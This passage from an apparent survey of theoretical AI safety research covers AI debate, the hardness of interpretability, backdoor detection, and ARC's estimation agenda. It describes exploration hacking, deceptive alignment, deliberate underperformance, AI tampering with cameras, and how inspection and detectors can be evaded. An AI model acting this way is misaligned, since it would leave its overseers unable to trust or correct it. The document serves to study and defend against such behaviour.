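All these guarantees describe near-optimal play, so Resolution's concern that training may not reach it applies to them all. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) offers some encouragement. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, both players approach an equilibrium on average if each keeps its regret low, where regret is the gap between a player's payoff and what the best fixed strategy would have achieved. But the paper's method assumes a procedure that can find good strategies among a vast number, and nobody has shown that gradient descent on a network does this.

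Buhl and colleagues are most concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. For example, it might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. This would normally put the model at a disadvantage against its opponent, but in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues one network played both sides, so it would lose nothing by withholding the same argument in both roles.

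One of their proposed checks is to freeze Alice, train Bob further and see whether her reward drops. A large drop would show that Bob had missed effective replies. If there is no drop, Bob may have none left to find, or he may still be holding back. They strongly expect that settling this will take new methods for looking inside the network.

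## How hard it is to inspect a model

A developer can read every weight in a network, but working out how the weights produce a particular behaviour may take an impractical amount of computation. Suppose a network has 100 components, and a researcher wants to find the smallest group that produces a certain behaviour on its own. There are 2^100 groups, or about 1.3 × 10^30. At a billion groups a second, trying them all would take about 40 trillion years.

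A problem can have a huge number of candidate answers and still be easy. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten numbers from a list of 100, yet anyone can find the ten with the largest total by sorting the list. A hardness result rules out such shortcuts, meaning that no polynomial-time method gives the right answer on every instance. It usually rests on the unproved assumption that some problems in NP cannot be solved in polynomial time (P ≠ NP). A polynomial-time method that works on most instances may still exist.

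### Undecidable questions

Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm, however long it runs, can correctly decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever send an email. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, discards its output and then sends an email. The checker's answer for the new program would reveal whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program. The same argument applies to any harmful act in place of the email.

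The theorem does not prevent anyone from checking a particular AI system, because it concerns all programs, including those that run forever with unlimited memory. A network that takes an input of fixed length and does a fixed amount of arithmetic always finishes, so a checker could in principle try every input. That would take far too long to be practical, but the theorem does not rule it out. An agent that keeps running and writing notes to itself is closer to Turing's setting, but limiting its steps and memory makes the problem finite again.

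Developers can also choose to build programs that are easier to check. An engineer who allows only loops with a fixed number of repetitions gets programs that always finish. The control program that keeps an agent inside one folder can be checked because its developer designed it that way.

### Explanations and circuits

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to explain individual decisions made by three kinds of model. In its example, a journal uses a model to accept or reject papers, and an author asks why it rejected theirs. The editor could give the smallest change that would have led to acceptance, the smallest set of facts about the paper that guarantees rejection whatever else it contains, or how often the model accepts papers with certain features.

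For a linear model, which adds up points, it is easy to find the smallest change that reverses a decision and the smallest set of features that guarantees it. Suppose a paper earns 5, 3, 2 and 1 points for four features, and the model accepts any paper with at least 6. A paper with all four scores 11. It still has 6 points without the most valuable feature, but only 3 without the top two, so the smallest change that leads to rejection is removing two features. The top two are also enough to guarantee acceptance, and no single feature is. Choosing features in order of their points works because each feature is worth the same whatever the others are. In a neural network, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others.

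| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that settles it? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given set of features settle it? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| How many inputs with given features does the model accept? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

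"Easy" means solvable in polynomial time. A coNP-complete problem is as hard as proving that a puzzle has no solution, and a #P-complete problem is as hard as counting a puzzle's solutions. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably stay hard even if NP problems could be solved instantly. People usually regard decision trees and linear models as transparent, but one question about each is hard to answer. The count for a linear model can be approximated efficiently, while under standard assumptions the count for a neural network cannot.

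Barceló and colleagues stress that these are worst-case results, and that how much computation an explanation takes is not the same as how well a person understands it. Later papers, including *Additive Models Explained* (2025) and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), apply the same kind of analysis to other types of model.

Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, the part of a network that produces a given behaviour. Finding the smallest circuit that matches the network on every input is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle, as the proof that verification is NP-complete shows. Take a network that outputs 1 if its input solves a certain puzzle and 0 otherwise. If the puzzle has no solution, the output is always 0, and an empty circuit reproduces it. If it has a solution, the circuit needs at least one component. A method that always found the smallest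 circuit would therefore also determine whether any such puzzle has a solution. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham analyse this family of problems in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025.

In practice, researchers use shortcuts. One is to go through the 100 components in order and delete each one if the behaviour survives without it, which takes 100 tests. Suppose the behaviour survives whenever the network keeps component A, or keeps both B and C. A researcher who tests A first will delete it and end up with B and C, while one who tests B first will end up with A alone. Both circuits preserve the behaviour, but the first is not the smallest possible.

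*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this kind of ambiguity perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery. It adds that the search scales to language models partly because researchers specify in advance which algorithm to look for, so they cannot discover one that nobody thought of. This seriously limits safety work, because the dangerous algorithm may be an unexpected one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

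### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection of a finished model can find certain hidden behaviours. A defender who only has to recognise the dangerous input when it arrives has an easier task. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, work out when that is possible. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on a particular input, the trigger, and normally almost everywhere else. They define a game:

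1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal model from a known class.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker replaces the model with another from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger and differs on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the normal model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and must say which.

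The trigger has to be random, because if the attacker could choose it, the normal and altered models could be interchangeable, and there would be nothing to detect.

The defender predicts what the normal model would have answered and raises an alarm if the actual answer differs. Suppose the class's VC dimension, the measure of flexibility from learning theory, is 100, and ε is one in a million. The defender runs the suspect model on about 10,000 random inputs and uses the results to predict the normal model's answer on the input in question. A classical learning method gets such predictions wrong at most 1 per cent of the time, and the chance that the sample includes any altered input is also at most 1 per cent. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 1 per cent and the miss rate at most 2 per cent. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote reduces the error to roughly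 the VC dimension times ε, here about 1 in 10,000. No method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

Near-certain detection is therefore possible exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. Rarer changes are easier to detect because they contaminate fewer samples. The condition is strict for large networks, since two-layer networks with a million parameters can have a VC dimension of about half a million, which would require ε to be far below two in a million. The exact method also takes exponential time, although Christiano and colleagues prove that any class with an efficient learning algorithm has an efficient defence.

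They also describe a defence that needs no sampling. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one bit of the input, and gives its answer at an end point called a leaf. If the inputs are random bits, only one in 2^30 reaches a particular leaf 30 questions down, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves at most one input in a million takes 30 or more questions. Suppose the attacker's change affects at most one input in 2^60. The normal and altered trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger, so the depths of those leaves must add up to at least 60, and at least one leaf must be 30 or more questions down. A random trigger almost never goes that deep in the normal tree, so the deep leaf is almost always in the altered one. The defender can therefore run the tree once on each input and flag any that takes 30 or more questions.

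This second method uses how the model reached its answer, which matters for deceptive alignment, the problem that motivated the research. A deceptively aligned model learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to act differently otherwise. The cooperative model it imitates corresponds to the normal model, and an input on which it defects corresponds to the trigger. But that input is not chosen at random, so the theorem does not apply directly. Christiano and colleagues also find a learning-based defense unsatisfying, because a similar learning process produced the deceptive model. A method that detects the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is in training might carry over better, but they have few examples of such methods.

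### Whether training produces hard instances

People regularly solve instances of NP-hard problems. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes Blum and Rivest's 1992 theorem that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden units can classify a given set of examples correctly. Developers nevertheless train networks with trillions of weights, because the theorem concerns a tiny network fitting the hardest sets of examples perfectly, whereas they use very large networks and accept a low loss. Verification is also NP-complete, yet tools have settled the ACAS Xu problems.

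The difficulty of inspection therefore matters most if training tends to produce networks that are hard to inspect. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographically hidden behaviour, but much more plausibly produces networks that are obscure in a looser sense. The usual loss does not reward networks for being easy to understand. Training against a detector could make matters worse, because it penalises only the bad behaviour that the detector flags.

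No theorem settles whether the worst case matters in practice, but experiments could help. One team could train known behaviours into networks of increasing size, and a second team could try to find them without being told what they are. If the work needed to find them grew exponentially with network size, that would be evidence that the worst case does matter. A method that succeeded on networks trained in the ordinary way might still fail on networks trained to evade it.

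ARC plans to avoid depending on the finished weights. Someone who watches two large primes being multiplied knows the factors of the product, while someone who sees only the product may never find them. A developer can likewise watch a network form, because they have the training data and can save every intermediate version. In a personal account of the research at ARC, one of its researchers describes a plan to record each new structure as training adds it to the weights, and to use these records to estimate how the model will behave. He believes any inspection method that has to withstand an adversary needs this kind of monitoring.

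The hope depends on ARC's no-coincidence principle, the idea that surprising behaviour always has a structural reason, and on a good way to record structure, which nobody has yet. The same researcher writes that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". An outside auditor who receives only the weights could not use the method.

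### The cost of reaching agreement

Unlimited computing power would remove the hardness of inspection, but not the need for people to tell an AI system what they want. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication this takes. N agents, some human and some AI, start with different beliefs about M objectives, each of which gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. They exchange messages until, with high probability, every two agents' expected scores for each objective differ by at most ε. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, any method needs at least on the order of

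M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. The agents in this model are rational, have unlimited computing power and receive every message correctly, so weaker agents would not need less.

With 1,000 objectives, ten agents and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 660,000 bits, ignoring a constant factor. That is about 80 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but the bound grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, M, so the conclusion holds only if there are an enormous number of separate objectives, such as one for each state of the world. The factor N² also includes the bits needed for the human agents to agree with one another, and a developer may not need that agreement.

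A stronger bound applies to a narrower class of methods, in which the agents first construct a shared starting belief in a particular way and no single bit changes anyone's beliefs too sharply. It adds a term proportional to the number of states. If 300 yes-or-no facts describe a state, there are about 2 × 10^90 states, and that much communication is impossible. People avoid this by using general rules such as "ask before deleting a file", which covers a vast number of states at once. The bound does not establish whether such rules capture enough of what people want.

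Nayebi also gives a method that always reaches agreement, but for the 1,000 objectives above and a failure probability of 0.01, its upper bound is on the order of 10^24 messages. The number actually needed could lie almost anywhere between the two figures. He advises agreeing on a small set of objectives and concentrating on the states that matter most for safety. Agreement alone would not be enough for safety, because a system can share a person's estimate of how good an outcome is and still act to bring about a different one.

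### Reading an impossibility claim

An impossibility result shows that a certain class of methods cannot reach a certain goal within certain limits. Other methods, a weaker goal or looser limits may avoid the result. For example, *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* claims that no system trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements supply the reward, can at once represent diverse human values closely, withstand attacks and changes of distribution, and train in polynomial time. Even if this is right, a developer could have two of the three, or accept a looser match to people's values.

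Yao (2025) makes a much broader claim in *The Alignment Trap*, that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible". Yao starts from the paradox that developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task, yet would need that list to teach safety, since the examples must cover every rule. The same reasoning would show that no network can learn to recognise cats, since nobody can list the rules for that either. Networks learn from examples without a complete list, though they make mistakes, so the paradox at most rules out perfection.

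The first of Yao's five mathematical "pillars" is that safe networks have measure zero, so a random choice of weights has no chance of being safe. The proof assumes that a small change to the weights can always make a safe network unsafe. This is false for a network that outputs max(0, wx) for inputs x between 0 and 1 and counts as safe if its output never exceeds 1. Every w up to 1 is safe, and at w = 0.5 the weight can move by almost 0.5 in either direction and the network stays safe. A small change can make a network unsafe only near the edge of the safe region. Yao's own experiment also contradicts the claim. Of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) met a safety threshold of 0.01, but if safe policies had measure zero, almost certainly none would have.

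The second main claim is that verifying safety is coNP-complete. This holds in the worst case, but it does not show that verifying any particular network is hard. Yao extends the result to systems that are allowed a small error rate, provided that the rate is below a threshold of about 2^(−m), up to a constant in the exponent, where m measures the system's expressiveness. He then argues that society would demand an error rate of one in a billion, and that this falls below the threshold for any sufficiently complex system. But the threshold shrinks as m grows. At m = 100 it is about 10^−30, far below one in a billion, so the theorem does not apply. For a fixed source of inputs, three billion tests without an error would be enough to establish an error rate of one in a billion.

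The third pillar, that learning about a one-in-a-million disaster takes more than a million real-world examples, holds for a system that learns only by waiting for disasters to happen. Engineers also use simulations, deliberately written examples and physical knowledge. The controller for the water tank needed no examples of floods.

The fourth pillar is the claim that safety rules contain more information than any feasible network can store, but Yao estimates neither quantity. Elsewhere he describes safety as "a highly compressible concept", which suggests the opposite. A related theorem assumes that only one of all possible behaviours is safe and concludes that safe behaviour is vanishingly rare. Like the counting argument for scheming, it counts possibilities, which does not show what training will find.

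The fifth pillar, that improving capability generally makes a system less safe, is supported by a verbal argument that capability benefits from broad patterns while safety depends on sharp exceptions. Researchers could test this by measuring whether the gradients for capability and safety point in opposite directions in real networks.

Yao argues that worst-case results matter in practice because a capable misaligned system would search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, so the worst case becomes the normal one. This is a good reason to care about the worst input to a given network. But the coNP result concerns the worst network for a given verifier, and searching for dangerous inputs does not make a system's own weights harder to check. The system would need some influence over its own training to do that.

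## Heuristic arguments as a substitute for proof

A proof about a network tends to be long or to give a loose bound. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studies this trade-off in transformers with a single attention layer, trained to output the largest of K numbers. It proves lower bounds on the models' accuracy in several ways and compares the proofs by how much computation they take and how tight their bounds are.

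Suppose such a model reads four numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can prove the model's exact accuracy by running it on all of the roughly 17 million possible lists, but checking every input is infeasible for larger networks. A researcher who works out how the small model finds the largest number can write a much shorter proof. For example, if the model attends most to the largest number and copies it, the proof might only need to check the 4,096 possible pairs of numbers. The resulting bound is lower than the true accuracy because the researcher must assume the worst about everything the proof no longer checks.

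Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a model better leads to shorter proofs. They also found that tighter bounds indicate more faithful explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations obtained by other methods. The main obstacle Gross and colleagues met was what they call compounding structureless errors, which come from the small irregularities left over after accounting for the pattern in the weights. If 100 of these irregularities each move an output by 0.01 up or down, a proof must allow for a total of 1, although the total is usually around 0.1 if their directions are unrelated. This gap grows through a calculation, as it does with interval bounds, so Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of the typical case.

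### The presumption of independence

A heuristic argument is a quantitative estimate derived from a system's structure by plausible but unproved steps, and subject to revision with new information. ARC has worked on such arguments for years. The most common step is the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a circuit that takes three random bits and outputs 1 if the first two are both 1 and the last two are both 1. Each condition holds a quarter of the time, so presuming independence gives an estimate of 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because both conditions use the middle bit. Someone who notices this can correct the estimate.

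The same reasoning applies to the average output of a neuron. If its input z is a standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1), the average of ReLU(z) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Without this formula, one could estimate the average by drawing random values of z and averaging ReLU(z). The output has a variance of about 0.341, so an average over N draws is typically wrong by √(0.341/N), and reducing that error to 0.001 takes about 340,000 draws.

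Suppose 100 of these neurons, each with its own independent input, feed a neuron in a second layer. Of the connecting weights, 55 are 0.1 and 45 are −0.1. The second neuron's input then has mean 10 × 0.1 × 0.399 = 0.399 and variance 100 × 0.01 × 0.341 = 0.341. The exact distribution of this input is complicated, but it is close to normal because the input is a sum of many independent terms. If we treat it as normal, a standard formula gives an average output of 0.4847. The true value is about 0.4843, and sampling would take more than a million draws to come that close.

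### Cumulant propagation

In a real network, neurons in the same layer share inputs, so their outputs are correlated and the independence assumption is wrong. The remedy is to keep track of the correlations. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, do this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks without attention. The simplest useful version of their method works as follows:

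1. Start with the means and covariances of the inputs.
2. Multiply by the weights of the next layer, which changes the means and covariances in a way that can be calculated exactly.
3. Treat the input to each neuron as normal, and use formulas to find the mean and variance of its output.
4. To estimate the covariance between two neurons' outputs, multiply the covariance between their inputs by the average slope of each neuron's nonlinear function.
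5. Repeat for every layer, and read off the mean of the final output.

The method never runs the network on an input. The slope rule in step 4 is accurate when two neurons are only weakly related. A ReLU neuron with a standard normal input has an average slope of 1/2, so the rule turns an input covariance of 0.1 into an output covariance of 0.025, close to the true value of 0.0258. For a neuron paired with itself, the rule would give a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, so step 3 calculates variances separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer shrank as networks got wider, and the method performed worse than sampling.

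Means and covariances are the first two orders of a series of statistics called cumulants. Third-order cumulants capture skewness, and in a normal distribution all cumulants above the second order are zero. The full method, cumulant propagation, tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K. It is more accurate in wider networks because each neuron sums a larger number of weakly related terms, so its input is closer to normal and the neglected cumulants are smaller. In a random network of width n, the covariance between two neurons' inputs is on the order of 1/√n, and the method's mean squared error shrinks like 1/n^K.

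### ARC's two conjectures

ARC hopes to find estimates of this kind for every network, including trained ones. One reason is the no-coincidence principle, named by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), who has returned to lead ARC, gives the example of simulated billiard balls that end up on one side of the table more often than a simple analysis predicts. He says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually found an analysis that roughly agrees with the experiment.

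The matching sampling principle turns this belief into a standard for judging methods. Averaging 1/ε² runs of a network on random inputs estimates its mean output with an expected squared error of ε² times the output's variance. According to the principle, for any architecture there is an estimator that does at least as well in about the same computing time. The estimator is given the weights and an explanation of their structure that is at most about as long as the weights. An explanation could simply contain the answer, so ARC requires the same explanation to work for many related questions and measures the average error on a randomly chosen one.

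The estimator must also be mechanistic. ARC has not formally defined this term, but its working rule is that the estimator may never assume that unseen inputs behave like the ones it has tried. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, the explanation gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0, and the estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would report an average of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would report 100/2^n, because it has learned the output on only 100 of the 2^n inputs. The rule forbids an assumption that would benefit a deceptive model, even though the resulting estimate looks perverse. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC expects a short explanation of that fact to exist, and the estimator could use it to report 1.

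Such an estimator can be far better than sampling if it uses the system's structure. Suppose an alarm goes off only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The estimator can use about three million samples in total to estimate each probability separately, then multiply them to get 10^−18, whereas sampling the alarm directly would take about 10^18 samples.

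The principle is only that a good explanation exists, which would be of little use if nobody could find it. ARC therefore has a second version, in which a procedure builds the explanation during training. This would roughly double the computation required. ARC can test both versions on one type of network at a time, but because "mechanistic" is undefined, people may disagree about whether a particular method counts.

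### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues prove their main result for MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The theorem assumes a fixed depth, an ε² no larger than about 1/n², and polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU. The estimate is for one particular network, whereas physics-style theories of wide networks usually average over random weights.

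The experiments used ReLU networks. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best methods beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a factor of 1,000. Sampling with evenly spread inputs improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of about 10.

The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the network's last nonlinear function with a test of whether a number exceeds 3, and estimated how often it does. Their method used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that budget, plain sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,700. For events 100 times rarer than that, or about one in 570,000, the new method had a relative error of under 30 per cent, while plain sampling's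 would typically be about 1,000 per cent. The method outperformed the alternatives until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than the sampling limit. Beyond that, nothing did much better than guessing zero.

The method has limits even on random networks. Its error grows with depth, while sampling's error does not, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed version fell behind sampling. It does poorly on narrow networks. It also often takes longer in practice, because the code spends most of its time on a small share of the operations. Wu and colleagues expect better engineering to fix the slowness.

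They also tried the estimates as a training method, by training a small network to copy a random one twice as wide. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the sampling errors in ordinary training differ from one step to the next and tend to cancel, while an error in the formula can push the weights the same way every time. Another possible reason is that the network stops being random once training begins.

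### Trained networks

The method relies on distributions inside the network being nearly normal. In a trained network, a few particular higher-order cumulants may matter a great deal, and a method that drops them would then give inaccurate estimates. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update advice about which deviations from normality to track after every training step. ARC expects this to be much harder.

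*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes earlier experiments on trained language models, which were transformers with one to four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular word, such as "tree", as the most likely next token. The chosen words had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could use about 100,000 model runs. The best results came from importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. ARC's own method split each run's final activations into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part, turning 100,000 runs into 10 billion synthetic ones. It beat plain sampling but not importance sampling.

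Hilton doubts that methods like importance sampling will be good enough to detect deception. Suppose a model behaves well unless it becomes convinced that the year is 2032. To find the bad behaviour by trying inputs, a tester has to produce one that convinces the model, and a capable model may notice inconsistencies in faked newspapers. An estimator that works from the weights would need only a distribution that includes some convincing inputs, so a tester who doesn't know who will be president in 2032 could randomise the name.

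ARC has published *AlgZoo*, a set of very small trained networks, as a test. It contains transformers and recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time) with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters. The next largest on which it has spent substantial effort has 432 parameters and looks for the second-largest number in a list of ten. ARC has failed to understand that network as fully. *AlgZoo* argues that models with a few hundred parameters probably have to become easy to understand before anyone can fully understand a model with billions.

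One participant in ARC's white-box challenge, in which entrants predict a network's behaviour from its weights, turned to AlgZoo for an easier problem and claims to have solved the 432-parameter network. In a comment on Christiano's post, the participant reports that the network's accuracy of 95.3 per cent can be calculated exactly from its weights, and that the network fails only when two numbers of neighbouring rank are too close together to separate. Outsiders can't check this because the code is private and an AI model wrote the published summary. In the same discussion, Christiano said that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone for ARC.

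### From estimates to alignment

ARC wants to use these estimates to train models that almost never cause a catastrophe. A developer would first build a catastrophe detector, for example a group of AI systems that carefully investigates what a model has done. One optimiser would search for distributions of inputs on which the detector is likely to raise an alarm, and another would adjust the model to make alarms less likely. Sampling is too slow if the alarms are rare, so the developer would estimate their probability from the weights.

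A dangerous event that is rare enough will probably never occur in training, just as 10,000 tests can miss a rare failure. In that case, gradient descent on sampled examples would do nothing to prevent it, however large its loss. A good estimate of expected loss computed from the weights would include the event's contribution at every training step. ARC argues that such an estimate would also catch a deceptively aligned model.

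The explanations behind these estimates could be as large as the network, and nobody would be able to read them. Christiano discusses a chess program that sometimes plays badly on purpose. ARC's tools would never report that the program was doing this, but they would estimate a lower chance of winning in those games.

The plan does not cover models that can fool the detector. ARC hoped to handle these with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag cases where an outcome looks good for an unusual reason. For example, a camera might show a diamond still in its vault because someone had tampered with the camera. ARC says that nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture and that work on it is mostly on hold.

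### Obstacles

A theorist who left ARC in January 2025 thinks the plan is very unlikely to work. The main worry is that some facts have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text does, so an explanation has to include this as a brute fact. But if brute facts are allowed, an explanation might also include the model's good behavior when asked as one, and this could leave deception undetected.

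ARC's current answer is to separate the data from the computation. Facts about the world can come from samples because, ARC argues, training has optimised a model's weights to look good to people, but nothing has optimised nature that way. Everything the network computes from those facts needs a mechanistic explanation. The search would also favour simple facts, such as the link between "Barack" and "Obama". The statement that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search would not favour it. The principle is reasonable, but ARC has yet to show that a procedure can make this separation in a network trained on real text.

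Another obstacle was deciding what to explain. A model may predict that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing gravity as the common cause, and a search for good explanations could waste compute rediscovering Newton's theory. ARC no longer expects to have to choose where to direct its effort. It now wants a single explanation of all the structure that training has put into the weights. The estimator would handle the unstructured detail, calculating more of it when given more time. This goal is clearer but more ambitious, and it moves much of the difficulty to a step that ARC cannot yet carry out even on a network with 432 parameters.

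The theorist also asked how an explanation should treat other agents. We can predict that a shop will have food on its shelves because its staff are competent and want to stock them. But if we predict that cameras will show a diamond because an AI system is competent and wants them to show one, we can't tell from this explanation whether the system will protect the diamond or tamper with the cameras. The same problem arises if the system builds another AI system to do the job. ARC accepts that aligning one system would not guarantee that the systems it builds are aligned.

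### What the weights do not contain

Another commenter on Christiano's post objects that alignment is not a property of a network, because the same action can be helpful or negligent depending on the user's intent and circumstances. The weights determine what a model computes, but not which differences in its behaviour matter to people, so even a complete explanation of the model would leave that question open.

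A different reader asked what would preserve the intended meaning of a safety property when ARC turns it into a loss function. Christiano answered that ARC is working for now on questions with an exact meaning, and that his ideas about referring to things we can't define exactly are far from complete. His replies elsewhere in the discussion suggest a partial solution, in which an estimator could answer the question "What is the chance that this would look horribly wrong if I investigated it?" This is easier for people than writing a specification, but it fails when a system can hide what it did from any investigation. ARC describes the choice of what to align a model to as the most neglected part of its agenda.

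### The odds

Christiano describes the agenda as two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely to be true, is that everything a network does has a good explanation. The second, which he puts at less than 50-50, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so that if gradient descent can produce a network, a similar search can explain it. His evidence is that mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. AlgZoo is evidence against the second bet so far, since a 432-parameter network is trivial to train but ARC has failed to explain it despite substantial effort. This evidence is limited because ARC's researchers worked by hand, while the bet is about automatic search.

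Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. He sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and presents ARC's work as a backup for that case. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

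## Physics-style theories of training

ARC's estimates concern one particular network, and any irregularity in its weights may matter. Physicists who study a gas, by contrast, ignore the individual molecules and predict the pressure. A growing group of researchers wants to treat neural networks the same way, by building effective theories, which are simplified accounts of large-scale quantities such as the average loss or the best learning rate. Researchers judge an effective theory by how well it predicts measurements.

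The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, shows how this standard differs from proof. Physicists derive it for infinitely many particles that do not attract one another. No real gas is like that, yet the law is very accurate for air at room temperature. It fails when a gas is close to condensing, and textbooks teach that limit with the law. An effective theory can hold despite exceptions outside its stated regime, whereas a single counterexample refutes a theorem. But an effective theory, unlike a theorem, needs experimental evidence, so one that nobody has compared with a real network has little support, however elegant its derivation.

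### A network that learns in steps

A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear functions. However many layers it has, it can only learn to multiply its input by a matrix. But its weights still multiply one another, so its training behaves in some ways like that of an ordinary network. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out exactly how the weights change during training.

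The smallest case has one input x, two weights a and b, and the output abx. Suppose the right answer is always sx, where s is the strength of the feature. If the input has variance 1, the loss is ½(s − ab)². With a very small learning rate, gradient descent becomes a smooth flow:

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab),

where time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Weights that start equal stay equal, and their product u = ab then obeys

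du/dt = 2u(s − u).

While u is tiny, it grows slowly because its growth rate is proportional to its size. Growth then accelerates and slows again as u approaches s, following the same S-shaped curve as an epidemic. Starting from u₀, the product u reaches half its final value at time ln((s − u₀)/u₀)/(2s).

If the network has two uncorrelated features of strengths 4 and 1, each with its own pair of weights and starting at u = 0.001, it has learned half of the strong feature by time 1.04 and half of the weak one by time 3.45.

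| Time | Strong feature (target 4) | Weak feature (target 1) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The loss hardly moves at first, drops sharply, stays nearly level and then falls again. This pattern comes from having two layers. With a single weight per feature, starting near zero, both features would be half learned at about time 0.69.

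The solution assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a tiny learning rate and specially arranged starting weights. Saxe and colleagues tested it in simulations without the special starting weights. A linear network with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves closely. So did a nonlinear network, though they warned that its match probably depends on the task. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that nonlinear networks also tend to learn simpler functions first.

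### Infinite width, described wrongly and then corrected

Another way to simplify a network is to let the number of neurons in each layer, its width n, go to infinity. Suppose a network computes (1/√n) Σ aᵢbᵢx, with each weight around 1 in size. The factor 1/√n stops the output from growing with n when the weights are random, and standard initialisation schemes have the same effect. To change the output by 1 at n = 10,000, gradient descent needs to move each weight by only about 0.5 per cent, because the 20,000 small changes all move the output in the same direction. At a width of a million, each weight needs to move by only about 0.05 per cent.

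In the infinite-width limit, a network learns even though its weights hardly move. The features computed by the hidden layers stay as they were at the random start, and training only changes how the network combines them. Theorists call this the lazy regime. In 2018 Jacot and colleagues showed that such a network trains exactly like a linear model with a fixed set of features, which mathematicians already knew how to solve. For the first time, theorists could calculate the expected test error of a certain kind of deep network.

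But ordinary networks do change their features, and a network with frozen features often needs far more examples to learn the same thing. The theorem was correct about the limit, so checking its proof could not have revealed this mismatch with practice. The mistake was in the choice of what to send to infinity and how.

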